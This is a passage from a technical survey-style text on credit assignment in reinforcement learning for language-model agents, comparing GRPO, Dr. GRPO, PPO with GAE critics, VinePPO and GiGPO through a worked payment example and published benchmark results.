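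*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out what a trainer maximises by scaling. For a task with success rate $p$ and a large group, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

So GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ across tasks instead of the average of $p$. Both objectives are highest when the agent solves every task, but they weight improvements differently. Under GRPO, a one-point gain in the success rate counts five times as much at 99% as at 50%. Whether that is a fault depends on the agent's purpose. A company that cares most about eliminating its last few failed payments might welcome the extra weight, but GRPO also gives extra weight to tasks that the agent almost never completes.

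Scaling also magnifies trivial differences, which is harder to defend. Suppose all ten payments succeed, but one attempt loses 0.1 for a badly formatted message. The standard deviation is then 0.03, and that attempt's scaled credit is −3, the same as if its payment had never arrived. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns more generally that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable.

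Liu and colleagues found a second bias in the factor $1/L_i$, which divides an attempt's credit across its tokens, so each token is penalised less in a long failure than in a short one. If two attempts in a group fail with credit −0.8, one after 500 tokens and the other after 5,000, the penalty per token in the second is a tenth of that in the first. Training therefore favours longer failures and shorter successes. An agent that repeats the same useless query until it runs out of steps would be penalised less per token than one that fails quickly.

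Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops the division by $\sigma$ and replaces $L_i$ with a constant. The result is RLOO up to a constant factor, plus the clip. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. With GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, the growth levelled off and wrong answers became much shorter, while accuracy held up. They also found the length bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. The experiments used single answers to mathematics problems, so they don't establish how much the correction helps an agent with tools. Self-Credit corrects the length bias differently, dividing by the total number of tokens in the group so that each token has equal weight whatever the length of its episode.

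### Groups that teach nothing

When all the attempts in a group get the same verdict, every credit is zero. In the payment example, ten attempts all succeed with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so about a third of the groups change no weights. The problem gets worse as the agent improves, and at a success rate of 99%, about 90% of groups are uniform. The share is the same at a success rate of 1%, where nearly all the uniform groups consist of failures. Some of those failed attempts may have been much better than others, but a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't record the difference.

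Larger groups are less likely to be uniform. With twenty attempts instead of ten, only 12% of the payment groups would be uniform, and with four attempts 66% would be. But with a fixed number of episodes, larger groups leave room for fewer tasks. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents in small simulated environments, varied this trade-off and tested the agents on three puzzle tasks. Agents trained with groups of four did better than those trained with groups of 32 on two of the tasks, by about four and five percentage points, and equally well on the third. Agents trained with groups of one did worse than those trained with groups of four on all three.

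Another remedy is to discard uniform groups and sample more tasks until the batch is full. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the credits in the remaining groups are then biased estimates of the true advantage, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. In the payment example, a success is 0.1 better than average. Its group-relative credit averages 0.09 across all groups of ten, but $0.09/(1-0.9^9) = 0.147$ in the groups with at least one failure, which overstates the gain from a success. The remaining groups also understate the loss from a failure, whose credit averages −0.81 instead of −0.9.

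This bias matters to anyone who reads the credits as measurements. It matters less for the update, because the discarded groups would have contributed zero. Leaving them out makes the average update larger without changing its direction, as long as the trainer draws the replacement tasks the same way.

Filters that go further do change the direction. Wang and colleagues rank tasks by the standard deviation of their verdicts and by default keep only the top 25%. *RAGEN-2* (2026) ranks them by variance, which gives the same order. The rationale is that when verdicts hardly vary, the task signal becomes weaker than the regularisation terms, which trainers add to keep the model close to its starting point or its outputs varied. These terms act on the weights whatever the verdicts are. This is a good reason to avoid groups with little variation, but the filter would usually drop a payment group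 with one failure in ten if evenly split groups were available. An agent with a rare and expensive fault would therefore get little training on it until the harder tasks were solved.

A trainer can also take the baseline from outside the group, from a critic or from the whole batch of tasks. Ten successful payments then get positive credit if other tasks in the batch went badly. The gradient stays correct on average, but differences in difficulty between tasks add noise to the credits.

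### Does the noise grow with the length of the episode?

Zhang estimates that the signal is a hundred times weaker over a hundred steps, but a later passage of the same survey contradicts this. The estimate assumes that the variance of the gradient is the number of steps $T$ times the variance of the verdict. A short derivation shows where that formula comes from and when it fails.

Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability at step $t$, so that the update is $(R-b)\sum_t g_t$. By the same identity that makes baselines harmless, $g_t$ averages to zero given everything that came before it. The terms from different steps are therefore uncorrelated, and their expected squares add up. If the verdict and the baseline both lie between 0 and 1, then

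$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|(R-b)\sum_t g_t\Big\|^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_t g_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^T \mathbb{E}\|g_t\|^2.$$

This always holds, but it is only an upper limit. Getting from there to $T$ times the variance of the verdict also requires assuming that every step contributes equally and that the size of the credit is unrelated to the actions. Even then, the increase is a hundredfold only if the signal and the variance of the verdict stay the same as the episode gets longer.

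Steps rarely contribute equally. For a choice between two actions with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$, parameterized by its log-odds, $\mathbb{E}[g_t^2] = q(1-q)$. An even choice contributes 0.25, while a step where the agent takes the same action 99.9% of the time contributes about 0.001, so about 250 such steps contribute as much as one even choice.

We can see the effect on learning by adding 96 formatting choices, each between two equally good layouts, to the payment example, which makes it a hundred steps long. Before this addition, with the average verdict as baseline, the trainer needed 8 episodes for the standard error of the check's update to fall to the size of its gradient.

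| The 96 added choices | Variance of the check's update | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Depend on other weights | 0.02 | 8 |
| Depend on the same weight, and the agent takes one layout 99.9% of the time | 0.029 | about 11 |
| Depend on the same weight, and the agent picks evenly | 2.18 | 872 |

The hundredfold penalty in the last row is real. In that row, the verdict depends on two steps, and the other choices are random and irrelevant but still move the weight that controls the check. Steps in a neural network also share weights, so we should expect some of this interference in practice, though how much depends on the network and the task.

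Longer episodes can also help. Suppose an agent must make the same kind of choice correctly at every step to succeed, and gets it right 99% of the time. In a one-step task, the ratio of the average update to its standard deviation, for the weight behind that choice, is about 0.1. In a hundred-step task, the ratio is about 1.2, because the success rate is 37% and a small improvement in the skill changes it a lot. But the longer episode takes a hundred times as many steps, and a hundred one-step episodes would give a ratio of about 1.0. The long task is therefore about as informative as the short one per step of computation.

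Zhang's later statement is therefore the right one. The danger in a long episode comes from uncertain choices that don't affect the verdict but add noise to the same weights that the relevant choices update. A constant baseline can't remove this noise, because each irrelevant choice still gets $R - b$. Using true advantages would remove it, since they are zero for irrelevant choices.

### The echo trap

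Zhang's survey also supports the claim about length with an experimental result, the "echo trap" that Wang and colleagues describe in *RAGEN*. They trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on a two-option gambling task, a box-pushing puzzle and a walk across slippery ice, and a 3-billion-parameter model on a simulated shop. Each batch had eight tasks, with sixteen attempts at each.

On the gambling task and the box puzzle, performance improved at first and then collapsed. Early attempts at the gambling task reasoned about the options in varied ways, but later ones repeated a fixed phrasing. The verdicts within each group became more alike before performance fell. On the ice task, with PPO, the standard deviation of the rewards dropped sharply at update 40, but the average reward didn't collapse until update 90. Once the size of the gradient spiked, recovery was unlikely.

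Keeping only tasks with varied results delayed the collapse in training. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping 75% of the attempts extended stable training from 100 to 140 updates, and keeping half prevented the collapse. This filtering helped GRPO only modestly. The full method also added a critic and changed the clipping and the penalties, so its success doesn't show that any one part helped.

The echo trap is a real failure, but it is weak evidence about long episodes. No episode in these experiments exceeded five turns, and training also collapsed on the gambling task, which has only one turn. PPO's critic assigns different credit to different tokens, yet PPO collapsed too. It collapsed later than GRPO on the gambling task and the box puzzle, but was less stable than GRPO on the ice task. Neither method collapsed on the shopping task. Loss of variety within groups fits these results better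 than episode length does.

Another finding from the study is more relevant to uniform credit. On the box puzzle, the model's written reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates, and agents trained to act without reasoning did about as well. Wang and colleagues also saw incoherent or invented reasoning in attempts that earned high rewards. They suspect that a sparse, late reward often fails to distinguish good reasoning from lucky trial and error. If so, rewarding these attempts is like rewarding the use of the outdated ledger because the check happened to save the payment.

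### Comparing the methods in practice

Some of the researchers behind Dr. GRPO later tested whether agents need anything more elaborate than REINFORCE. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, a collection of training environments, compared GRPO, PPO with a critic that works turn by turn, plain REINFORCE, and REINFORCE with *return batch normalisation*. This last method computes the return $Z_t$ from each step onwards, then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation over all steps of all episodes in the batch:

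$$c_t = \frac{Z_t - \operatorname{mean}(Z)}{\operatorname{std}(Z)}.$$

The method needs neither a critic nor repeated attempts at the same task. The researchers report that it matched or beat both PPO and GRPO across eight environments, though they also note that PPO got the best results on Sudoku, which they attribute to a well-trained critic. PPO did poorly on Minesweeper, where they think the critic was inaccurate. GRPO did reasonably well on single-turn reasoning tasks but fell behind on Sudoku and a number-guessing game.

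Those two games give rewards at individual turns, and GRPO adds them into one total before comparing attempts. The gap was smaller in mathematics and question answering, where rewards are sparser. This suggests that much of the gap came from using turn-level information that GRPO discards. If the final verdict is the only reward and there is no discounting, return batch normalisation gives every step of an episode the same credit, just as GRPO does.

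Discounting makes the credits differ according to each action's position in the episode, not its responsibility for the outcome. The *GEM* experiments used a discount factor of 0.9 for games and question answering. With ten payments and one failure, that factor gives a return of 0.73 at step 1 of a successful payment and 1 at step 4, against a batch average of 0.77. Before scaling, opening the ledger would then get −0.04 even when the payment succeeds, and submitting would get +0.23. The baseline is still the same for every action, so it introduces no bias, but submitting gets more credit than opening the ledger only because it comes later.

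Discounting gives the agent a reason to finish quickly. In a guessing game, the agent must find a number between 1 and 50 and is told after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. With a discount factor of 0.9, it learned to halve the remaining range each time, which takes about 5.6 guesses. With 0.999, it used up its guesses without finding the number. GRPO provides no such incentive when it compares undiscounted totals, although a trainer could add one by lowering the verdict for each extra step.

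The study's clearest evidence for baselines is an ablation on agents with tools. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, plain REINFORCE failed to teach the agents to use their tools, even though they tried them often at the start. The researchers suspect this was because failures gave no negative signal. Rewards of +1 and −1 provide that signal, and are equivalent to subtracting a constant baseline of 0.5 and doubling the updates. But they didn't increase tool use in mathematics, and they led to excessive tool use in question answering. Normalising rewards over the batch, which moves the baseline as the agent's success rate changes, worked in both.

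## Learned value functions and temporal-difference returns

In the payment example, the least noisy baseline was the value of the state before step 3, but a trainer has to estimate that value. Trainers usually train a *critic* for this, a second model that takes the episode so far and predicts the verdict. Training minimises the squared error $(V_\phi(s_t) - R)^2$ of a critic with weights $\phi$. In a given state, the average squared error is smallest when the critic predicts the average verdict from there, which is the state's value. Because the prediction changes as the episode goes on, the trainer can also use it to give different steps different credit, which a group average can't do.

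### Temporal-difference errors

The *temporal-difference error* is the reward at a step plus the change in predicted value across it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where the value after the last step is 0. Take $\gamma = 1$ for now. If the verdict is the only reward, $\delta_t$ is just the change in the prediction, except at the last step, where it is the verdict minus the last prediction. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show that with an exact critic the average of $\delta_t$ for an action is that action's advantage. In the failed payment, an exact critic predicts 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 before the four steps. The errors are −0.4, 0, −0.5 and 0, the same as the true advantages.

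A critic can learn from these errors too. The trainer moves $V(s_t)$ towards $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ instead of towards the verdict. This is called *bootstrapping* because the target includes the critic's own prediction for the next state. Pignatelli and colleagues describe how repeated updates of this kind bring the predictions closer to the true values, but the verdict's influence moves back only one step per pass. Suppose the critic starts at 0.9 everywhere. One pass over all the states corrects the predictions just before submission, a second corrects the one before the check, and a third corrects the one before formatting. If the critic works token by token, the verdict could take thousands of passes to affect predictions at the start of a long episode.

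### Looking further ahead

The trainer can wait longer before relying on the critic. The *n-step return* adds up the next $n$ rewards and then the predicted value of the state reached. Subtracting $V(s_t)$ gives an estimate of the advantage, and the predictions in between cancel:

$$\hat A_t^{(n)} = \sum_{l=0}^{n-1}\gamma^l r_{t+l} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{n-1} \gamma^l \delta_{t+l}.$$

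The *λ-return* is a weighted average of all the n-step returns, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each extra step. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) is the λ-return minus $V(s_t)$, and it simplifies to

$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\big(\hat A_t^{(1)} + \lambda \hat A_t^{(2)} + \lambda^2 \hat A_t^{(3)} + \dots\big) = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

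With $\lambda = 0$, the credit is the step's own temporal-difference error. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, it is the verdict minus the predicted value, $R - V(s_t)$. The table applies the formula to the failed payment, using an exact critic and one that always predicts 0.9.

| Critic | λ | Step 1: outdated ledger | Step 2: format | Step 3: skip check | Step 4: submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
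| Exact | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Exact | 0.95 | −0.85 | −0.48 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Exact | 1 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Stuck at 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Stuck at 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.77 | −0.81 | −0.86 | −0.9 |
| Stuck at 0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Even with an exact critic, the harmless formatting step gets negative credit when $\lambda = 1$, because its credit then includes the effects of whatever the agent did later. If the agent had later run the check, formatting would have received +0.5, so the errors average to zero, but they still add noise. For a weight that sets the log-odds of opening the current ledger, the gradient averages 0.08 at both settings, but its variance rises from 0.014 with $\lambda = 0$ to 0.046 with $\lambda = 1$.

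The stuck critic causes bias, which is a worse problem. With $\lambda = 0$, the ledger and the check get zero credit in every episode, successful or not, so the policy never improves at either, no matter how many episodes are collected. With $\lambda = 1$, the same critic is only a constant baseline of 0.9, and the credit estimates are noisy but correct on average. Raising $\lambda$ therefore increases variance but makes the estimates less dependent on the critic.

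Schulman and colleagues got their best results on simulated walking robots with $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99, and found that $\lambda = 0$ introduced too much bias. But their robots received a reward every hundredth of a second, while an agent judged only once, at the end of an episode, may go hours without one.

An *eligibility trace* does the same sum in the other direction. GAE looks forward from each step and collects the later errors. A trace instead keeps a running record of earlier steps and sends each new error back to them. For the critic's weights the rule is

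$$e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + \nabla_\phi V(s_t), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi + \beta\,\delta_t\, e_t,$$

where $\beta$ is a step size. When the agent skips the check and the predicted value drops by 0.5, the state before step 3 receives the full error, the one before step 2 receives $\lambda$ times as much, and the one before step 1 receives $\lambda^2$. Sutton's 1988 paper introduced this fading weight, and the method is now called TD(λ). If the weights stay fixed until the episode ends, the total update is the same as with λ-returns. Traces are useful for learning during an episode, while language-model trainers usually have the whole episode on file and can compute the forward sum.

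### How PPO uses the critic

PPO, which GRPO takes its clip from, uses GAE credits where GRPO uses group-relative ones. For a policy and critic that share a network, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposes maximising the clipped objective minus a multiple of the critic's squared error, plus a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied.

In their version, the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, usually far fewer than an episode, and the trainer sums the errors over only those steps. The trainer can then update the policy before there is a verdict. If the segment ends just after the agent opens the outdated ledger, an exact critic already assigns that step −0.4. But such an update uses no outside judgement, so its quality depends on what the critic learned from earlier episodes. Language-model trainers more often wait for the verdict,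 treat each token as an action, and give the reward at the final token.

The order of the updates also matters. Schulman and colleagues used the old critic to compute the policy's credits, and only then trained the critic on the new data. In the extreme case, a critic trained first could memorise the batch and predict every verdict from the start of each episode, so all the temporal-difference errors would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

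### What discounting does to early steps

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, a verdict that arrives $k$ steps after a choice is weighted by $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this weight is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.007 after 500. The −0.4 for opening the outdated ledger would shrink to −0.15 if the verdict came 100 steps later and to −0.003 if it came 500 steps later, while a mistake of the same size on the last step would keep its full weight.

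Schulman and colleagues treat both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ as ways to reduce noise. They point out that a $\lambda$ below 1 causes bias only when the critic is inaccurate, while a $\gamma$ below 1 causes bias even when the critic is exact, because it changes what the critic predicts. By their rule of thumb, discounting drops effects more than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away, which is 100 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

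Discounting can also reverse the sign of a step's credit. Suppose a thorough check takes 40 extra steps and raises the success rate from 80% to 100%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the delay multiplies the value of the later success by 0.67, so skipping the check looks better (0.8 against 0.67). That might be right if time is worth that much to the agent's users, but a trainer who chose the discount only to reduce noise would get an agent that skips worthwhile checks.

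The problem is much worse if the trainer discounts every token. Over the 131,000 tokens of an average SWE-bench episode in the set-up Zhang cites, even $\gamma = 0.9999$ would shrink the verdict to two millionths of its value at the first token. Language-model trainers commonly set $\gamma = 1$, which removes this bias. But if they keep $\lambda$ at its usual 0.95, the final error has a weight of only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ for a token 100 places earlier, so the critic's predictions have to supply the rest of that token's learning signal.

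### Measuring the critics of language models

A critic can be checked by running the policy many times from the same point. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on competition mathematics this way. It generated 256 continuations from each reasoning step, took the share of correct answers as the true value, and compared it with the critic's prediction.

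The critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value for at most 65% of steps, and for fewer early in training. Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic ranked the best one highest. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance (20%). Estimates from nine fresh continuations picked the best step much more reliably, so the differences between the steps were large enough to detect.

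The same critics scored well on the standard measure, *explained variance*, with values from 0.7 to 0.9. Explained variance is the share of the variation in verdicts that the predictions account for. A critic could produce both results by mostly learning which problems are hard. Suppose the model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that recognises the two kinds and never changes its prediction during an attempt has an explained variance of 0.81, but all its temporal-difference errors before the last step are zero. Explained variance alone is therefore poor evidence that a critic can divide credit among steps.

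Researchers disagree about where in a response critics make the largest errors. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the critic's error grew as the reasoning went on. They suspect that the critic had memorised early steps, which resemble the training data, and generalised poorly to the more varied later ones. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found the strongest bias in the earliest tokens. When they used ordinary PPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write long reasoning before answering competition problems, its responses soon became much shorter and its scores fell.

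These findings are compatible because the two teams looked at different stages of training. Yuan and colleagues plotted the predictions of a critic that started as a copy of a reward model. Reward models learn to score finished responses, and this one gave low scores to unfinished text, so its predictions rose as the response got longer. This rise made the temporal-difference errors positive, and GAE added them up into large positive credits for early tokens.

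Yuan and colleagues attribute the shrinking responses to this bias. But position alone can't be the whole explanation, because extra credit that is the same for every possible token at a given point cancels on average, like any baseline. More likely, tokens that made the response look nearly finished raised the prediction more than tokens that opened a new line of reasoning.

### Repairs

Yuan and colleagues made two changes to PPO and called the result VC-PPO. First, before training the policy, they froze it, sampled responses from it, and trained the critic to predict the actual verdicts. Second, they gave the critic and the policy different values of $\lambda$. The critic learned from the full verdict, with $\lambda = 1$, so the signal didn't fade before reaching early tokens, while the policy kept $\lambda = 0.95$ to limit noise.

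The table shows their scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | no critic | no critic | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |

The last row is the most informative about credit. With $\lambda = 1$ for the policy, the critic serves only as a baseline, and the model did worse than with GRPO. The critic helped when its later predictions also entered the credits. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. The two scored about the same on science and programming tests, for which the training data was much less useful.

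GAE can subtract any critic's prediction $V(s_t)$ without adding bias, but the critic's predictions for states after the action can add bias, and they remain in the formula whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. Yuan and colleagues also argue that any critic can supply the policy's credits without adding bias, but this holds only when $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0$, for example, the critic stuck at 0.9 removes the check's gradient altogether.

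The same laboratory, ByteDance Seed, added further changes in a system called VAPO. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, set the policy's $\lambda$ according to the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so the weights add up to a twentieth of the response's length. The correction is smaller than it looks. However long the response is, the final error reaches the first token with a weight of about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, so early tokens still get nearly all their credit from the critic's predictions.

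VAPO scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5 for PPO and 50 for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that has no critic. Removing any one of three repairs to the critic put VAPO below DAPO. It scored 11 without the critic's initial training, 33 without separate values of $\lambda$, and 45 without the length adjustment.

But the ten-point lead over DAPO overstates the critic's contribution. VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, which DAPO doesn't do, and it scored 54 without this training. The competition has 30 problems, so the remaining four-point lead is little more than one problem.

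These scores also do not show that the repaired critics can tell good steps from bad ones. Yuan and colleagues used training loss and explained variance to judge when the critic was ready, but in experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues, critics that ranked steps near chance also had high explained variance. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, lists the critic's accuracy and the choice of $\lambda$ among the unsettled questions.

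### Critics for whole steps

All of these critics worked token by token on single responses. An agent's episode also has breaks where a tool returns its result, and predicting once per step gives the critic a much shorter chain. In the same SWE-bench set-up, an average episode has 64 steps, so with $\lambda = 0.99$ the final error still reaches the first step with a weight of 0.53.

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, train a critic of this kind by bootstrapping. It consists of two models, one for the value of a state and one for the value of an action, where an action is everything the agent writes in one step. Each learns from a slowly updated copy of the other, marked with a bar:

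$$Q(s,a) \;\to\; r + \gamma \bar V(s'), \qquad V(s) \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\bar Q(s,a)\big].$$

The arrow means "is trained towards", and $s'$ is the state after the step. The policy then learns by REINFORCE, with $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ as the credit for every token in the step. If the critic were exact, every token in which the agent decided to skip the check after opening the outdated ledger would get −0.5, and the formatting tokens would get 0. Credit is still uniform within a step, so if a long step contains one bad sentence, its good sentences get the same credit as the bad one. Zhou and colleagues suggest a token-level baseline for long steps, which reduces the noise.

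The critic can also reuse old episodes, because what happened after the agent skipped the check doesn't depend on how often the current policy would skip it. The trainer estimates the average over actions by sampling new ones from the current policy. PPO, by contrast, discards its episodes after a few updates.

Zhou and colleagues report that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much interaction as on-policy methods such as PPO, across several language tasks and with models of up to 7 billion parameters. This reduction is valuable when each attempt involves a person or a slow website. Computation does not fall by the same factor, because the method trains two extra models and keeps sampling new actions. They also report that an earlier method, which bootstraps over tokens, took more than ten days to converge on one task, while imitating successful episodes took less than a day.

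Working step by step doesn't guarantee an accurate critic, as PPO's poor result on Minesweeper in the GEM experiments suggests.

### Critics in longer episodes

Yue and colleagues argue that critics have a higher performance ceiling than group-relative methods. Unlike those methods, a critic can reward the useful steps of a failed attempt, and it can apply what it learned on one task to another. Repeated attempts take more compute as episodes get longer, and a critic doesn't strictly need them. VAPO still scored higher with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems (60) than with one attempt at each of 8,192 (55).

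Longer episodes make the critic's task harder, though. Each episode provides only one verdict, whatever its length, but longer episodes contain many more kinds of state for the critic to evaluate. Pignatelli and colleagues add that each action affects a smaller part of the outcome as environments grow more complex, which makes it harder to learn values that separate good actions from bad ones. The correct values also change as the policy changes, so Yue and colleagues set the critic's learning rate at twice the policy's to help it keep up. A critic also takes memory, which Kazemnejad and colleagues put at 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, including the data needed to train it.

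The published evidence suggests that a critic is worth training when its estimates have been tested against continuations from the states that matter, and that step-level critics are more promising for agents than token-level ones. The gains from VC-PPO and VAPO, however, come from mathematics, where the model has all the relevant information and no tool or website can return something unexpected.

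An agent's critic often lacks such information. Suppose the two ledgers look identical in the transcript. The best possible prediction is then 0.9 before and after the agent opens one, and it falls to 0.8 when the agent skips the check. In the failed payment, the temporal-difference errors are 0, 0, −0.1 and −0.8. The policy can still learn correctly from them, because submitting after a skipped check gets +0.2 in the four cases out of five where the payment succeeds and −0.8 in the fifth, which averages to zero. But in this episode the submission gets most of the blame only because that is when the wrong details were revealed.

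## Comparing different actions from the same state

A trainer who can return the agent to an earlier state can see how different actions turn out from there, instead of relying on a critic to predict how the episode will end. If one attempt runs a check and another skips it, nothing the agent did before that state can explain a difference between their verdicts. Later choices and chance still can, but their effects average out over repeated attempts. The comparison therefore isolates an action's effect better than any other method that uses only verdicts. The attempts can be *branches*, which are new continuations from a saved point, or finished episodes that happened to pass through the same state.

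### Branching at every step

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that critics rank steps poorly, then proposed VinePPO, which keeps PPO's clipped updates but replaces the critic with branches.

1. The trainer saves the *prefix* at every step of a training episode, meaning everything up to the start of that step.
2. The current policy continues from each prefix $K$ times, by default nine, and each branch gets its own verdict $R_k(s_t)$.
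3. The average of these verdicts estimates the value of the state.
4. The credit for a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. After the last step, the episode's own verdict takes the place of the estimate.

$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K R_k(s_t), \qquad c_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

Every token in a step gets the same credit. The trainer uses the branches only to estimate values and doesn't update the policy on them.

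In the failed payment, the averages approach 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 as $K$ grows, so the credits approach the true advantages. With nine branches, the credits are still rough. For example, the credit for formatting is the difference between two independent estimates of 0.5, and it has a standard deviation of 0.24. But the gradient is correct on average with any number of branches, which may not be true with an inaccurate critic.

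The idea dates from 2015, when TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, had a "vine" variant that branched in the same way. It needed simulators that could restart in the middle of an episode, which were rare. Mathematics problems don't need one, because feeding a partial solution back to the model restores the state exactly. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested VinePPO on school and competition mathematics in 2024, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Each training iteration took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and twice as long for the large one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy with a ninth of the updates and a third of the total time for the small model, and in about two thirds of the time for the large one. Increasing the number of branches from one to three and then nine raised accuracy and shortened total training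 time.

VinePPO's value estimates were within 0.05 of the true value for 70–90% of steps, compared with at most 65% for the critic. Most of these must have been steps where the outcome was nearly settled, because nine branches can't measure a value near 0.5 that precisely. If the true value is 0.5, the closest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both off by more than 0.05.

VinePPO runs most of its branches from reasoning steps that turned out to have little or no effect on the chance of success. This is practical for a short solution but not for a long episode. With nine branches at each of 64 steps, the agent would have to finish 576 branches and take about 290 times as many steps as in the original episode.

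### Repeated states in finished episodes

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid that extra work by searching finished episodes for states that occurred more than once. Their method, GiGPO, begins like GRPO, with eight attempts at a task from the same starting state. Agents often retrace their steps, so many attempts reach the same web page or room, sometimes twice in one episode. Feng and colleagues call a repeated state an *anchor state* and compare what followed each visit.

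Write $Z_{i,t}$ for the discounted return from step $t$ of attempt $i$, and $G(s)$ for all the visits to state $s$. GiGPO computes one advantage for the whole episode and one for the step:

$$A^E_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}_j(R_j)}{F}, \qquad A^S_{i,t}=\frac{Z_{i,t}-\operatorname{mean}_{(j,u)\in G(s)}(Z_{j,u})}{F}, \qquad c_{i,t}=A^E_i+\omega A^S_{i,t}.$$

The divisor $F$ is either the group's standard deviation or 1, and Feng and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1. With no discounting and $F=1$, the local credit $A^S$ is the verdict minus an estimate of the state's value. This matches the credit from a critic with $\lambda=1$, except that the estimate comes from other visits to the state instead of a trained model.

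Discounting allows actions to be compared even within one successful episode. In an example from WebShop, the simulated shop, an agent opens the wrong item on a results page, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. Both choices led to success, but opening the wrong item gets a smaller return because the purchase came more steps later. In another attempt, the agent clicks to the next page instead and fails, so that choice ranks last.

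*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a step gets no local credit if no other visit matches its state or if all the matching visits had the same return. The step then has only the episode's advantage, as in GRPO. In the household simulator ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one visit. Finding the groups and computing the local credits added 0.54 seconds to each training iteration, which otherwise took about 363 seconds.

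The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| | GiGPO, $F$ = standard deviation | 86.7 | 65.0 |
| | GiGPO, $F=1$ | 86.1 | 67.4 |
| 7 billion | GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| | GiGPO, $F$ = standard deviation | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| | GiGPO, $F=1$ | 90.2 | 75.2 |

These gains are large, but later experiments show how much they depend on the set-up. *SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 81.8 on ALFWorld and 72.2 on WebShop, which is higher than GiGPO's WebShop score in the table. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a newer 4-billion-parameter model, GiGPO did no better than GRPO on average over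 three environments (59.9 against 60.1). Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and even within one set-up the size of the gain varies from task to task.

SALT instead merges steps that start in the same state, take the same action and lead to the same next state. It then gives each merged step the average GRPO credit of the attempts that contain it. A step that only one attempt took keeps that attempt's credit. SALT raised GRPO's scores in the same set-up to 85.2 and 74.7.

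### What matching does to the payment

Suppose the agent attempts the payment ten times. Eight attempts open the current ledger and two open the outdated one, of which one runs the check and succeeds while the other skips it and fails. With no discounting and no division by the standard deviation, the steps of the failed payment get these credits:

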